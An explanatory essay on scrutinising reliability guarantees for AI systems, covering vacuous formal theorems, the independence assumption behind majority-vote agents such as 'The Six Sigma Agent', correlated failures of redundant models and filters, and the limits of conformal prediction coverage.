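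Another test is to look for a contradiction among the hypotheses, which doesn't require a finished proof. Failing to find one doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent. The best evidence of consistency is an example that satisfies all of them at once. Readers can ask for such an example in ordinary papers too. For a guardrail theorem, it would be one concrete system that meets every premise and still does useful work.

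### What the tests have found

Mei and Douglas were translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function from optics, in the quarter of the complex plane where real and imaginary parts are both positive. There are infinitely many, and the reference work lists them in order of absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed that the list contained all of them in order of increasing real part.

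No such list exists. The imaginary parts of the zeros shrink towards zero along the sequence. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of any zero gives another zero, so the function also has zeros with arbitrarily small real parts, and some of these must be smaller than the real part of the first zero on the list. The hypotheses contradict each other, so the theorem was vacuous.

The proof compiled, and the language-model judges all accepted the statement as a faithful translation. Only the vacuity check flagged it. This case is a good illustration of the check but weak evidence of how well it works in general, because Mei and Douglas built the check in response to the case.

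The vacuity check has a mixed record on other people's datasets. Across three of them, it raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms. Two of the three had no finished proofs to test, so there it could only look for statements that trivial methods could prove. It was more useful when combined with language-model judges and a program that plugs in numbers. In a test on 367 undergraduate problems, 9.2% of the statements the combined method accepted were wrong, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5 alone. But the combined method also flagged 14.7% of the correct statements, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.5 alone.

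One Olympiad problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word made of two letters that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that the word does not repeat with any period smaller than N, including zero. But every word repeats with period zero, because shifting it by zero letters leaves it unchanged. No word could satisfy the hypotheses, so a prover could "solve" the problem in a few lines without any combinatorics. Excluding zero is enough to fix the error, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.

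Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. That count includes the 199 axioms and placeholders and 79 counterexamples, and it counts a defect more than once if it appears in several versions, so it isn't the number of vacuous theorems.

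Automatic provers are good at finding such defects by accident. According to the same paper, an AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a formal version weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

Checks that use only the text of a statement take less work. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had AI models translate 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, and searched the results for eleven suspicious patterns. In some translations, the conclusion was just "True". Others stated that an object exists without giving any of its properties, or had "True" as a hypothesis where the exercise had a real condition. GPT-5 defined a central concept as "True" 14 times. Any theorem concluding that such a concept holds is trivial, although the theorem itself can look sensible. In a safety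 proof, the equivalent would be a definition of "safe" that every system meets, so a reviewer has to read the definitions as well as the theorem.

The share of statements that matched at least one pattern ranged from 0.6% for Gemma4-31B to 4.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Far more were wrong in other ways. Only 1.9% of GPT-5's statements matched a pattern, but when Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the translations with the original exercises, it rated just 45.1% of GPT-5's files as faithful. The researchers caution that they haven't calibrated these ratings against expert review.

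Vacuity tests can also miss errors in formal models of the world. In one 2026 study of such models, an audit flagged all six vacuous statements but missed errors in the model's rules. A rule can be wrong without contradicting anything. If someone had typed a daily limit of 5,000 instead of 500 into the payment system, the rules would still be consistent, the proof would still use its goal, and every vacuity test would pass.

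## Checking independence assumptions

An independence assumption rarely contradicts the other premises, so vacuity tests will seldom flag it, and only data can show whether it holds. It is worth checking because theorems about redundancy mostly rely on it to get low failure rates. If a filter misses 5% of harmful messages, five such filters that are independent would all miss the same message only about 3 times in 10 million. A developer who assumes independence can make the calculated failure rate as low as they like by adding filters, without collecting any more data.

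### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides by majority vote among language models. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million. The paper claims that the system meets this standard with up to 13 voters that are each wrong 5% of the time.

The system splits a job into small actions, such as extracting the line items from an invoice. Five voters attempt each action, and a program groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group is big enough, a language model picks the best answer in it. Otherwise the system adds four voters at a time, up to a total of 13.

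The main theorem assumes that each voter is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of voters n, it then bounds the chance of a wrong majority by

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This is the binomial formula, and the proof is fine.

The trouble starts with the results table, which lists 3.4 defects per million under "Experiments". The appendix explains that the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". So they are the theorem's output and not a count of failures, and the paper never gives the number of actions tested. The headline "14,700× reliability improvement" is 50,000 defects per million for a single voter divided by 3.4. The figures also don't match the formula:

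| Voters, each wrong 5% of the time | Defects per million in the paper | Defects per million from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 11 | not given | 5.8 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.03 |

The figure for 13 voters is exactly the Six Sigma limit, so it is probably just the target.

The correct figure of 1.03 applies to a system that always uses 13 voters, but the real system stops after five if at least four agree. On a yes/no question, all the wrong voters give the same answer, so the system would stop on a wrong answer whenever four or five of the first five voters were wrong. Even if errors were independent, this would happen about 30 times per million, almost nine times the claimed rate.

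The paper reports contested votes, such as 3–2 splits, on about 11% of actions. This figure seems to have been measured, and it fits the theorem badly because independent 5% errors would produce votes that close at most 2.3% of the time. The voters may err more than 5% of the time, their errors may be dependent, or the grouping program may be separating correct answers that are worded differently.

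### Random seeds and hard tasks

Patel and colleagues justify independence by giving each voter a different random seed. Separate seeds can make errors independent on any one task, but errors are still dependent overall because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose every voter is always right on 90% of tasks and has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of the other 10%. Each voter is then wrong 5% of the time. With 13 voters, the majority is wrong on half of the hard tasks, or 5% of all tasks, which is no better than a single voter.

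The usual measure of dependence is the correlation between two voters' errors,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 for voters using the same model, 0.18 after increasing the randomness of its answers, and 0.08 for models from different families. They also give a formula for the failure rate of correlated voters:

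(1 − ρ) × (failure rate if independent) + ρ × p.

With 13 voters and a correlation of 0.08, this comes to about 4,000 defects per million, more than 1,000 times the headline figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the number of voters, so going from 5 voters to 13 only reduces the rate from about 5,100 per million to 4,000.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. No algebra is needed to see that something is wrong, because voters with a correlation of 0.99 behave almost like a single voter, and a single voter is wrong 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

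ρ = (0.0000034 − failure rate if independent) / (p − failure rate if independent),

or about 0.00005 for 13 voters. The paper's version has p − 0.0000034 on top, which gives one minus the right answer. The 0.99 is also for 11 voters, who would miss the target even with no correlation at all.

The paper presents the correlation formula as an upper bound, but the proof covers only one kind of dependence, in which all the voters are right or wrong together with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. Other kinds of dependence can make the majority wrong more often. Suppose that seven randomly chosen voters are wrong on 2.34% of tasks, exactly one is wrong on 48.62%, and none is wrong on the rest. Each voter is still wrong 5% of the time, and each pair still has a correlation of 0.08, but the majority is wrong on 2.34% of tasks, almost six times the formula's bound.

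Thirteen voters form 78 pairs, and both members of any given pair are wrong on 0.63% of tasks, so the average task has 0.491 pairs in which both are wrong. A wrong majority requires at least seven wrong voters, who form 21 such pairs, so at most 0.491/21 of tasks, or 2.34%, can have a wrong majority. If the measured error rate and correlation are exactly right, this is the best bound they support, and it allows 23,400 defects per million tasks.

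A long test would be better evidence for 3.4 per million. By the rule of three, it would need about 880,000 independent actions without a failure. Testing independence instead would be even harder. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.00005 takes about 400 million tasks for one pair of voters, and more than 5 million even if the team pools all 78 pairs. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about flight software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it as an axiom.

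The paper's error analysis points towards shared errors. Patel and colleagues write that voting failed only when a task was ambiguous or needed knowledge that none of the agents had. A gap in knowledge common to all agents is a well-known cause of shared failure, but they take this finding as confirmation that errors are diverse. At a failure rate of 3.4 per million, they would have expected one failure in every 294,000 actions, so they would have needed a very large test to notice a pattern in the failures.

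### Earlier evidence that failures coincide

Software engineers had the same idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the method to 1978. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on 27 versions written independently at two universities. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software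 experiment*). Proponents of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code points out, language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

Language models that grade other models' work also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

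n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so any number of judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to at most about five independent ones. This equivalence applies to the variance of the judges' average, not to the chance that the majority is wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyzes majorities with a model in which one hidden factor drives the shared errors. For agents that are right 80% of the time, typical correlations between open-weight models from different families leave 21% to 90% of a single agent's error, however many agents vote.

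Authors can use an independence bound without overselling it. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents review each other's work, and includes a theorem in which the review error shrinks exponentially with the number of independent reviewers. Yang and colleagues call this a "best-case bound" and add a version in which the error has a floor when reviewers are correlated. They also report that going from one reviewer to three on a set of programming problems raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8%, at about 2.6 times the cost.

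### Testing two copies of one model

To test whether two components fail independently, a team can run both on the same tasks and count how often both fail, only one fails, or neither does. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* with pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order or applying a refund policy. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code checked both outputs. Before collecting data, the authors registered their hypotheses and analysis for 18,000 tasks, 6,000 for each of three pairings.

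In the first pairing, both agents were copies of Mistral Small 24B:

| Outcome | Observed tasks | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2,177 | 879 |
| Only the first fails | 189 | 1,487 |
| Only the second fails | 52 | 1,350 |
| Neither fails | 3,582 | 2,284 |

At least one of the two copies of the agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 90.0% of those. The second copy succeeded on only 8% of the tasks where the first failed, so it would make a poor backup.

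Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents never saw each other's output. In one of these, two copies still failed together on 83% of the tasks where either failed.

Changing the second model reduced the overlap from 90.0% to 73.6% with Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same vendor, and to 79.5% with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's higher overlap doesn't show that switching vendors made things worse, because Ministral failed on 51% of tasks and Gemma on only 37%. Ministral often failed alone, which increased the number of tasks on which at least one agent failed and so lowered the share on which both did.

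The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It was about 780 for two copies, 130 for the same-vendor pair and 110 for the different-vendor pair. The last two do not differ significantly, so the data do not support the registered prediction that changing vendor would reduce dependence further.

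The paper discloses that the decision to emphasise the odds ratio came after seeing the data. On the measure registered in advance, two copies were also significantly more dependent than the different-vendor pair. A bigger limitation is that the study tried only one substitute of each kind, and the substitutes differed in ability as well as origin. The results are a good reason not to use a copy as a backup, but weak evidence that vendors don't matter.

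In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) found that using different models for two stages of a system did not make their errors less correlated. The system first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. On one dataset, the correlation between errors at the two stages was 0.51 whether one model did both jobs or two different models did them. On the other, it was close to zero either way. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the tasks to pair each first-stage result with a second-stage result from a different task. This suggests that the errors were correlated because some tasks were hard for every model. Li's stages did different jobs, which may explain why sharing a model mattered less than it did for Bhardwaj and colleagues.

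The choice of labels can also create artificial correlation. In an earlier version of Li's experiment, the second label was the first label under another name, and the average correlation was 0.78. With a separate second task, it was 0.30.

### Why dependence hurts backups but helps chains

A redundant system fails only if all its components fail. A chain, in which every step must work, fails if any step does. Positive dependence usually has opposite effects on the two. Li illustrates this with two events that each have a 5% chance of happening:

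| | Independent | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails (a chain fails) | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail (a redundant pair fails) | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The average number of failures per run is 0.1 in both columns. With correlation, the failures occur in fewer runs, so more runs have no failures and more have two. The chain therefore fails 15% less often, while the redundant pair fails 6.7 times as often.

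The Mistral pair shows the same thing on a larger scale. Multiplying the agents' success rates predicts that both will succeed on 38% of tasks, but both succeeded on 60%. Multiplying their failure rates predicts that both will fail on 15%, but both failed on 36%. A reviewer can therefore often be a little less concerned when a paper multiplies success rates along a chain, because the error tends to understate reliability. When a paper multiplies the failure rates of backups, the result is likely to understate the risk that they all fail. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) lists as an open question whether the layers of protection around AI agents fail independently enough for stacking them to provide real assurance.

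With three or more events, positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee that a chain benefits. Li gives an example with three events that each have a 50% chance, where each pair happens together 27% of the time. The chance that at least one happens could be 73% or 96%, compared with 87.5% if the events were independent.

### Bounds that don't assume independence

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds use only the components' individual success rates. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

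max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

Suppose four components each succeed 75% of the time. The lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is the sum of their success probabilities minus m − 1, where m is the number of components, so here it is 3 − 3 = 0. The upper bound is 75%, and independence would give 31.6%. The probability can actually be zero, because each component could fail on a different quarter of the tasks, leaving no task on which all four succeed. The bounds are much more useful when the components are reliable. If four components each succeed 99% of the time, all four will succeed on between 96% and 99% of tasks.

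The same bounds apply to failures. If four filters each miss 1% of harmful messages, all four could miss the same 1%. If their failures were independent, all four would miss only one harmful message in 100 million. Unless we know something about how the failures are related, the last three filters add nothing to the guarantee.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that fitting a statistical model of the dependence can give the wrong joint probability. In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, fits these rates exactly and predicts that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Another distribution with the same individual and pairwise rates gives 33.0%.

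They simulated data from the second distribution and used the fitted model to calculate a 95% lower confidence limit on the chance that all three succeed. The limit was below the true value in only 36% of simulations with 250 observations, and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around an incorrect value, 39.2%. When the simulated data came from the fitted model itself, the limit was below the true value in 94% to 96% of simulations. A user could not tell from the individual and pairwise rates which of the two distributions had produced the data.

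An alternative to assuming independence is to consider every joint distribution that fits the measurements. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and a joint distribution gives each pattern a probability. A linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum subject to linear constraints, can find the lowest probability that all four succeed. The constraints use a Clopper–Pearson interval for each measured rate, with the error probability divided among the intervals by the union bound. If the tasks are independent draws, the result is a valid lower limit however the components depend on each other.

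On 717 tasks, four copies of one model all succeeded 53.3% of the time. Using only the individual and pairwise success rates, the linear program certified a lower bound of 24.6%, and adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. A team that has run all four components on the same tasks can get a higher bound by counting how often all four succeed, which here gives an exact 95% lower limit of about 50%. The linear program is for teams that have tested the components only in smaller groups.

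The same approach works for majority votes. If we know only that 13 voters are each wrong on 5% of tasks, the majority could be wrong on up to 9.3% of tasks, which is worse than using one voter. A pairwise correlation of 0.08 lowers this to the 2.34% calculated above. It falls to one in a million only if we assume full independence.

### A case where independence was too pessimistic

Assuming independence can understate a voting system's reliability. In *More Agents, More Reliable*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard codes, then took a majority vote on each code. For seven substances with at least two codes, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. If the failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about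 three runs, but they never did.

The lack of overlap between the two models' failures is weak evidence that their errors are negatively correlated. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others, so the 70 runs are much closer to seven independent observations than to 70. If Gemini's substance were chosen at random from the seven, it would fall outside Qwen's three with probability 4/7.

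The only wrong vote had a cause that the independence calculation didn't include. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two voters had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the voting procedure like any other component, because the system fails at least as often as the procedure does. They calculate that if the procedure failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. Even with a nearly perfect procedure, voting did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini.

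The guarantee in The Six Sigma Agent also depends on its voting procedure. The theorem assumes that the program never groups a wrong answer with a right one and that the language model never picks a bad answer from the winning group. Even with perfect voters, the system could reach 3.4 defects per million only if these two steps together caused at most 3.4 errors per million. The program groups answers whose numerical representations are at least 85% similar, so it could easily group two invoice totals that differ by one digit.

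## Checking a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees that its set of candidate answers includes the right one with probability at least 1 − alpha. This probability is called coverage. The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than independence, and it doesn't require the model to be accurate.

Suppose a company has a model that sorts users' messages into ten categories, such as fraud, threats and spam, and gives each category a probability. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, works like this:

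1. Train the model, then take n labelled messages that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a score for how badly a category fits a message. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that category.
3. Compute the score of the correct category for each calibration message. The threshold is the kth smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.
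4. For a new message, return every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration messages and alpha = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new message contains every category with a probability of at least 15%.

If the messages are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the unknown score of the new message's correct category is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it is no higher than the threshold and the set includes the correct category. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so it is above the threshold and the set leaves out the correct category. The coverage is therefore exactly 90%. Ties can only raise it. For other values of n,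 rounding k up can also raise it, but by less than 1/(n + 1).

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any score function, however badly the model fits the data. Conformal risk control, which sets the threshold in CORA, extends the method to other kinds of loss.

This theorem passes the restatement test. None of its premises includes an error rate, and the 10% comes from counting ranks in real data. The guarantee doesn't follow without the calibration step. People can also check exchangeability before the system has failed, by looking at where the calibration messages came from, and sometimes they can ensure it. If the company wants to classify an archive of a million old messages, it can draw the calibration set from the archive at random. For next month's messages, it can only predict that exchangeability will hold.

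The guarantee assumes that the score does not depend on the calibration data, an assumption that is easy to overlook. A team might try several models on the calibration set, keep the one with the smallest prediction sets, and then calibrate it on the same data. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after efficiency-oriented model selection*, show that selecting a model this way lowers coverage.

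### Coverage for each case

The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for some groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could have 95% coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If under-25s are 4% of patients and the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else, overall coverage is 95.04%.

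Patients would prefer an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true value given their own age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result showing that a method can't guarantee this for every patient under every possible distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length for almost all cases. The exceptions are cases whose exact features recur with positive probability, as they might if the only feature were blood type.

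A finite dataset will contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 points in similar patients, but might lower it by 40 in a tiny group of patients most like this one. The data would almost certainly look the same whether or not it does, so a method that has to work in both cases must usually include 40 in its range. The same argument applies to every other number. We can avoid this problem by assuming that similar patients respond similarly, but then the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

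Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Even if all the errors fall on one such subgroup, its error rate is then at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. The intervals would be very wide, but they prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. The difficulty comes from guaranteeing coverage for every possible subgroup of that size. If the groups are few and chosen in advance, a team can calibrate each one separately, as Rahman and colleagues did for the fields an agent fills in. Each group then needs enough calibration cases, at least nine for alpha = 0.1. With fewer, k is larger than n and the method must return every label.

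Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post about when prediction sets are helpful warned that people will read a set with a single label as a confident answer, when its accuracy may be well below 1 − alpha. If half the sets have one label and are right 84% of the time, and the rest contain the true label 96% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%.

### Coverage for one calibration set

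The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, but a company normally draws one set and uses it for every later message. An unlucky draw gives a threshold that is too low, and the error rate stays above 10% until the company changes the threshold.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, we can work out how much this matters. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage is the share of the population whose scores are at or below it. Replace each calibration score with the share of the population at or below that score. These n shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and coverage is the kth smallest of them. The kth smallest of n such numbers has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For alpha = 0.1, this gives:

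| | n = 99 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(90, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Middle 90% of calibration sets | 84.7% to 94.4% | 88.4% to 91.5% |

With 99 calibration messages, 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that, with high probability, the calibration set drawn gives split conformal methods coverage near the target.

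A team that wants a stronger guarantee can raise the threshold. If it uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, coverage is at least 90% for 97.5% of calibration sets. The claim then has both an alpha of 10% and a delta of 2.5%, but the prediction sets are larger.

### Useless models also pass

Suppose the company replaces its model with one that gives each category a random score. The threshold will be close to the 90th percentile of these scores, so each category is in the set about 90% of the time. The average set contains nine of the ten categories. The correct one is among them 90% of the time, as the theorem guarantees.

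Barber and colleagues describe a method that is even less informative. With probability 1 − alpha it returns every possible value, and otherwise it returns nothing. It doesn't use the data, yet it has coverage of 1 − alpha for every individual case, which useful methods can't achieve.

A coverage figure therefore gives no information about the model unless it is reported with the size of the sets. The random model would not meet the claim that "the set includes the right category 90% of the time and contains 1.4 categories on average."

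### Filtering false claims from a language model's answers

Conformal factuality applies the same idea to text. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims, scores how well supported each one is, and keeps only those that score above a threshold. For each calibration question, the method finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim, then picks one of these values by rank, as before. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, then with probability at least 1 − alpha, all the claims left in its answer are true.

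Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on biographies, competition mathematics and questions from search engines, giving the models reference material with each question. To see what happens when exchangeability fails, they calibrated the filter separately on two sets. One had 50 examples from an earlier study, written by GPT-4 and labelled by people. The other had 50 questions answered by the same model that wrote the test answers. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially for high targets, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scoring methods held up with Qwen3-4B but not with Llama-3.2-3B.

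This comparison has two weaknesses. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even when the data are exchangeable, so a small shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-5-nano labelled the other set, so the labeller changed along with the author of the claims. In a check on 200 claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. That makes GPT-5-nano about as reliable as a student, but a claim is "factual" under this guarantee if the labeller called it factual.

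In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. When 25% of the true claims in the test answers were replaced, replacing 10% in the calibration answers was not enough to bring factuality back to the target. Replacing 25% was enough, as the theorem predicts, because the calibration and test answers were exchangeable again. But the filter then deleted far more claims and left many more answers empty.

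An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. Suppose the filter empties 60% of answers, and a quarter of the rest contain something false. Factuality is then 60% + 30% = 90%, but a user who receives any text has a 25% chance of being misled. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that aren't empty, the factuality of those answers, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At high factuality targets, all the scoring methods kept few of the true claims. A better scorer can help with this, and it doesn't have to be large. On the biographies, a small model that checks whether the reference supports a claim did at least as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

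### Changing the settings after calibration

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies two settings that operators often change: quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable outputs.

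Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the right answer from the prediction set, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds are the square root of that, 2 to 1, and the right answer gets 33%. At 0.5, the odds are squared to 16 to 1, and it gets 6%. If the team calibrated at a temperature of 2 and the threshold admits answers with a probability of at least 20%, the right answer is in the set at 2 but not at 0.5.

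Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four benchmarks with a fixed list of possible answers. They combined three number formats with four temperatures to get 12 configurations, calibrated under each one, and measured coverage under each. The target was 90%. These are the averages over the eight models when the deployed model used a 4-bit format and a temperature of 0.5:

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
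|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Calibration luck can't explain these drops. The smallest calibration set had 2,500 cases, for which the standard deviation of coverage is 0.6 percentage points.

Temperature seems to matter more than the number format. On MMLU-Pro, averaging over all three deployed formats at a temperature of 0.5 gave 64.8%, close to the 63.9% for the 4-bit format alone. Averaging over all four deployed temperatures with the 4-bit format gave 84.2%. These averages don't establish the authors' conclusion that either setting is enough to cause a problem by itself, because the calibration settings could still differ from the deployed ones in both temperature and format.

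The size of the effect was hard to predict. On the fourth benchmark, which involves choosing actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On DBpedia-14 with the 4-bit format, coverage under the worst calibration was 89% for one model and 22% for another. A mismatch can also push coverage above the target, but the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum coverage. The paper proves this with an extreme case in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so coverage is zero.

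One remedy is to calibrate under every configuration that might be used and keep the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all the tests but made the prediction sets larger. Mixing data from all 12 configurations into one calibration set failed, with coverage of only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. The mixture gives valid average coverage only if the deployed system uses the configurations in the same proportions.

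Other methods allow for changes in the data, and some adjust the threshold as labels arrive, but they still need assumptions. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) points out that even the method with the fewest assumptions requires the user to choose which kinds of shift it should cover.

### Are prediction sets any use?

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that these guarantees help people make decisions, a criticism Hullman summarises on Gelman's blog. People want to know about the case in front of them, but the guarantee is about an average. Acting on predictions often changes the data, which breaks exchangeability. Researchers also pay too much attention to coverage and too little to width, although two data points are enough for 95% coverage. With two calibration points, the threshold would be the third smallest score,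 which doesn't exist, so the prediction set contains everything. Finally, people can often correct a bad decision later, in which case "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct".

Hullman accepts most of this but not the conclusion. Suppose a doctor diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network whose probabilities are unreliable. The doctor could look at the network's top answer or at a fixed number of top answers. A conformal set has the advantage of growing when the network is unsure, and it may remind a hurried doctor of a condition they overlooked. Hullman argues that nobody can tell whether this helps without studying the particular decision and the alternatives. Gelman added in the comments that correcting mistakes later doesn't help with a single large decision. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points,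 the point prediction is a loss, but the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning.

Gelman's example is a good argument for reporting uncertainty, but it doesn't favour sets over probabilities. A reader of a later post gave a case where sets do worse. A chatbot may assign heartburn a higher probability than a heart attack and should still send the user to hospital. Suppose the chance of a heart attack is 5%, and missing one is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip. The user should clearly go to hospital, but a set limited to diagnoses with a probability of at least 15% would omit the heart attack. Its coverage could still be 90%, because coverage counts all misses equally.

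In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman describes an experiment in which people labelled images with no help, with a model's top answer, with its top ten, or with a 95% conformal set. On images like those the model had trained on, the sets were little better than the other displays, and for some kinds of image they made people less accurate. On distorted images, people did slightly better with the sets, even though they averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones.

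People may have benefited on distorted images because the conformal sets were longer than the top-ten lists, rather than because they were calibrated. The sets contained the right label for 95% of the distorted images people saw, and the top-ten lists for only 83%. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the guarantee fails, as Hullman acknowledges, because coverage held up. A preregistered randomised trial, which its authors described in the comments on the earlier post, made a fairer comparison. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee, which is evidence that varying the size of the set can help.

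Recht is right that coverage doesn't establish usefulness, and the empty answers in Chen and colleagues' tests are a clear example. Prediction sets can still be useful, as Hullman argues, but whether they are depends on who uses them and for what. A paper that claims its sets are useful therefore needs an experiment as well as the theorem.

### What to check

The first thing to check is who drew the calibration set, and from what source. A random sample of the deployed system's traffic is best. A public benchmark or another model's output supports a guarantee only for cases like the ones it contains. The paper should also state who labelled the data, how many cases there were, and whether anyone used the data to choose the model, the prompt or the score.

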